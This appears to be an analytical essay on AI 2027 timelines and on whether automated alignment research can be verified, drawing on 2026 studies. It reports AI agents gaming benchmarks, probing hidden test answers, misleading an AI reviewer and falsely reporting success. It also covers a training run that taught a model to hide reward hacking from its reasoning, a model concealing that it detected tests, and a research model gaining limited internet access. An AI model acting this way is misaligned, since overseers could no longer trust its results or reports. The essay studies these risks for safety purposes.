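When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its writers' single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, only faster and more cheaply. In July 2025, the group noted that updates to its forecast had pushed the median back by another year and a half. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, while in *AI 2040* it would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in.

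Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. In their model, AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half, so the overall speed relative to normal is half the progress multiplier plus one half.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Progress multiplier | Overall speed, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
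| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | about 5 |
| September 2027 | 50 | about 25 |

The doubling METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026 is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI help caused the whole increase, the multiplier would be about 3, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, which would make the overall speedup from AI help 1.8 and the multiplier 2.6.

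Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. That is possible, but METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. If AI caused all of the increase, the multiplier could be from 1.6, slightly behind the scenario, to 5, which OpenBrain passes only in spring 2027. Lorica adds that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, which would mean a multiplier of 1.8.

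The two measures are only roughly comparable. METR measured how fast the models' scores improved, whatever the cause, while the multiplier covers algorithms alone. The conversion therefore depends on the assumption that algorithms account for half of normal progress. If they account for only a third, a doubling due to AI implies a multiplier of 4, and if they account for two thirds, it implies 2.5. METR also compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when AI already gave some help, whereas the multiplier is relative to a company with no AI help, so the true multiplier could be higher. It could also be lower, because progress may have sped up less outside the well-specified tasks that METR measured.

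METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be close to the original date in *AI 2027* and well before the 2030 date in *AI 2040*, which the group published four months before METR's report.

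Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than their forecast for later years, because it mostly extended existing trends. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story. The rough match between the forecast and events in late 2026 supports the part they were more confident about, but it is weak evidence for a jump in the multiplier from 3 to 50 in eight months.

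## Whether automated alignment research can be checked and can keep pace

Defenders and critics of automated alignment research disagree about whether people can tell good alignment research from bad, whether the AIs' reasoning will stay readable, and whether alignment work will keep pace with capabilities, or companies will slow down if it doesn't. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project had few experiments to draw on when they wrote, but by the end of 2026 there was some evidence on each question.

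### Experiments with a clear score

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme tested whether AI agents can do alignment research when a computer can score the results. In one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the weak-to-strong problem that Aschenbrenner had worked on at OpenAI. A small model taught a model eight times its size to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the share of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's potential accuracy that the larger model recovered. For example, if the small model gets 60% of the comparisons right and the larger model could reach 80% with perfect labels, a larger model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

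Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

The methods did not always work on other tasks or models. Anthropic reported that the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second best made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had earlier scored 78% on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their implementation was at fault, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data.

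Some copies gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and the copies found new ones after each fix.

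*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader task. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small model, such as deception, leaking private information or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the model's results on any one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

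The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

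Another trial came closer to the actual strategy of having a model help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is a good result for about 2,400 training examples, though Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit score.

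Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. The figure excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A task with a score is the easy case because nobody has to judge whether a method worked. People had already done the difficult part by choosing the benchmarks. A benchmark showing that a small model tells fewer lies under pressure cannot show whether a much smarter model would hide a plan for months. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing good tests.

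### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research without a clear score could go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing it are not scheming. In their account, a company that follows the strategy must estimate how likely each new model is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the model and uses it to assess the next one.

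Nobody can measure that probability directly, because a company can't give a superhuman model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the model it wants to deploy. Experts disagree about such judgements and can be wrong in the same direction.

On questions like these, a reviewer's approval does not show that the research is correct. If a company trains the AI systems that do its research on reviewers' approval, the training removes only the errors reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

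Individual results may therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch many such errors today, but the work will become harder to check.

A company could also combine sound results in the wrong way. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same assumption, with a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. A reviewer who read every paper carefully could still miss that they share an assumption.

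The Anthropic studies suggest this worry is realistic. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. In the April study, agents without distinct starting points soon settled on similar ideas. Ten papers by copies of one model may therefore contain much less evidence than ten papers by different research groups.

Scientists in other fields recover from shared errors because later work exposes them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Researchers might discover an error about alignment only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

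The amount of research also makes it harder to check. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. People would have to rely on AI-written summaries, so they would need to trust the AI that wrote them.

Bowkis and colleagues make a strong case that this failure is possible, but they do not estimate how likely it is. Human researchers would have to make many of the same judgements without AI help, and the claim that AI errors will be harder to spot rests more on reasoning than on measurement. They propose an experiment that would help, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

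### Starting with work that people can check

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had proposed a way around part of this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which recommends first automating the work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. One example is an experiment on whether a training method reduces lying, since other researchers can repeat it and test its predictions. Carlsmith is less hopeful about conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as adequate evidence of safety, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers have worked that way for centuries and still disagree about most of the big questions.

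Automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to check conceptual work. For example, they could test whether physicists from other fields can use a model's help to reproduce recent string theory results that the model has never seen. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

This order of work is sensible, but it still requires judgement at the start. Carlsmith concedes that the safety case for the first automated researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He hopes that people can do this without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues add that even routine experiments involve judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. A method that helps physicists check string theory also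 might not help with checking a safety case, where there is no known answer to compare with.

### Whether a useful AI researcher is already too dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the strategy altogether because they think an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. They argue more broadly in their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

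Carlsmith discusses a closely related claim, that any AI able to do science as well as the best human scientists would scheme by default. One argument for it is that such research requires a system that understands its own situation and plans towards long-term goals, and that systems like this tend to scheme. Another is that a system this capable would start to ask itself what it really wants, and discover that this differs from what people want.

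Defenders reply that the first automated researchers do not have to solve the whole problem. Leike aimed for a roughly human-level system, and Carlsmith asks only for one that matches the best human experts. People can judge work at that level if, as Leike assumed, evaluating research is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues found that this still holds for their agents' work, since they could check a solution in far less time than they would have needed to think of it. Carlsmith adds that an agent might not need long-term goals to do a limited task, such as a single interpretability experiment. He also thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and he expected the first automated researchers to resemble those models if such researchers arrived soon.

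But evaluation is easier partly because people usually trust one another's motives. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. The same story from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. Someone reviewing a colleague's code looks mainly for honest mistakes. With a scheming AI, the reviewer must also look for sabotage and consider whether the AI is withholding good ideas, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

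The 2026 studies support the defenders on narrow tasks, where agents produced useful results and the researchers caught crude cheating. These results do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, which concerns systems able to solve the whole problem. Carlsmith's reply to that objection depends on near-human systems making enough progress before companies replace them with far more capable ones.

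### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A company could tell an honest AI researcher from a scheming one much more easily if it could read the system's reasoning. Aschenbrenner hoped this would work for a while, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on it. But training can accidentally spoil this check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

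Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs track actual hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, yet anyone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement.

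In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This supports both Aschenbrenner's view that simple measures can help keep reasoning honest and OpenBrain's decision not to train Safer-1's reasoning to look nice. It also shows that a company can lose the advantage by mistake. A similar accident with Safer-1 could leave OpenBrain with a model that only looks like the aligned Safer-2.

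Models may also leave things out without any such penalty. Lermen cites tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in which researchers found signs in its internal activity that it had detected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 29% of transcripts, but the model's output mentioned being tested in only about 1%.

New designs could make the text even less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual step-by-step sequence. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a similar change to Agent-3. Lermen expects automated researchers to add to the pressure toward such designs, because a system tasked with making models more capable may adopt unreadable reasoning if it works better.

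Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. According to the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*, he expects chain-of-thought monitoring to last about another four years, partly because the alternatives perform worse, though he accepts that it will probably end eventually. If he is right, the first automated researchers might still reason in readable text, which the AI Futures Project considered much more hopeful than its own story.

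### Whether alignment keeps pace

Lermen shares Aschenbrenner's worry that automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment tests are less reliable, because a model can behave well when it recognises a test but can't fake an ability it lacks. Some alignment questions are also conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

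Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers also struggle with reward hacking and vague goals. These problems should slow capabilities research too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But mistakes in capabilities research usually do less harm. A company can try again after a failed training run, while a flawed safety case may lead it to deploy a model that it cannot recall.

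The August study shows that alignment research can also move quickly where good benchmarks exist. Lermen's argument applies more strongly to the rest of the field. Chen and colleagues share some of this concern, and worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because some fixes take so long to test. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas only by keeping each training run to about half an hour. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and an agent would need many such runs to learn whether a fix had helped.

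### Whether companies slow down

If alignment falls behind, a company can still hold back capabilities until alignment catches up. Carlsmith considers this restraint extremely important even for a company that has successfully automated alignment research.

OpenAI has made some real sacrifices for safety since Aschenbrenner complained that companies were unwilling to do so. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in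 alignment tests.

These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, so Aschenbrenner's complaint is no longer entirely fair, but the delays were modest. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. By comparison, the committee in *AI 2027* has to consider giving up a two-month lead.

Each time OpenAI explained its decision, it also had a clear reason to act, because a model had reached the internet or done badly on a test. Aschenbrenner was more worried about a model that passes its tests for reasons nobody understands while a rival is close behind. The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe would produce that situation, and OpenAI's record in 2026 offers little evidence of how a company would respond.
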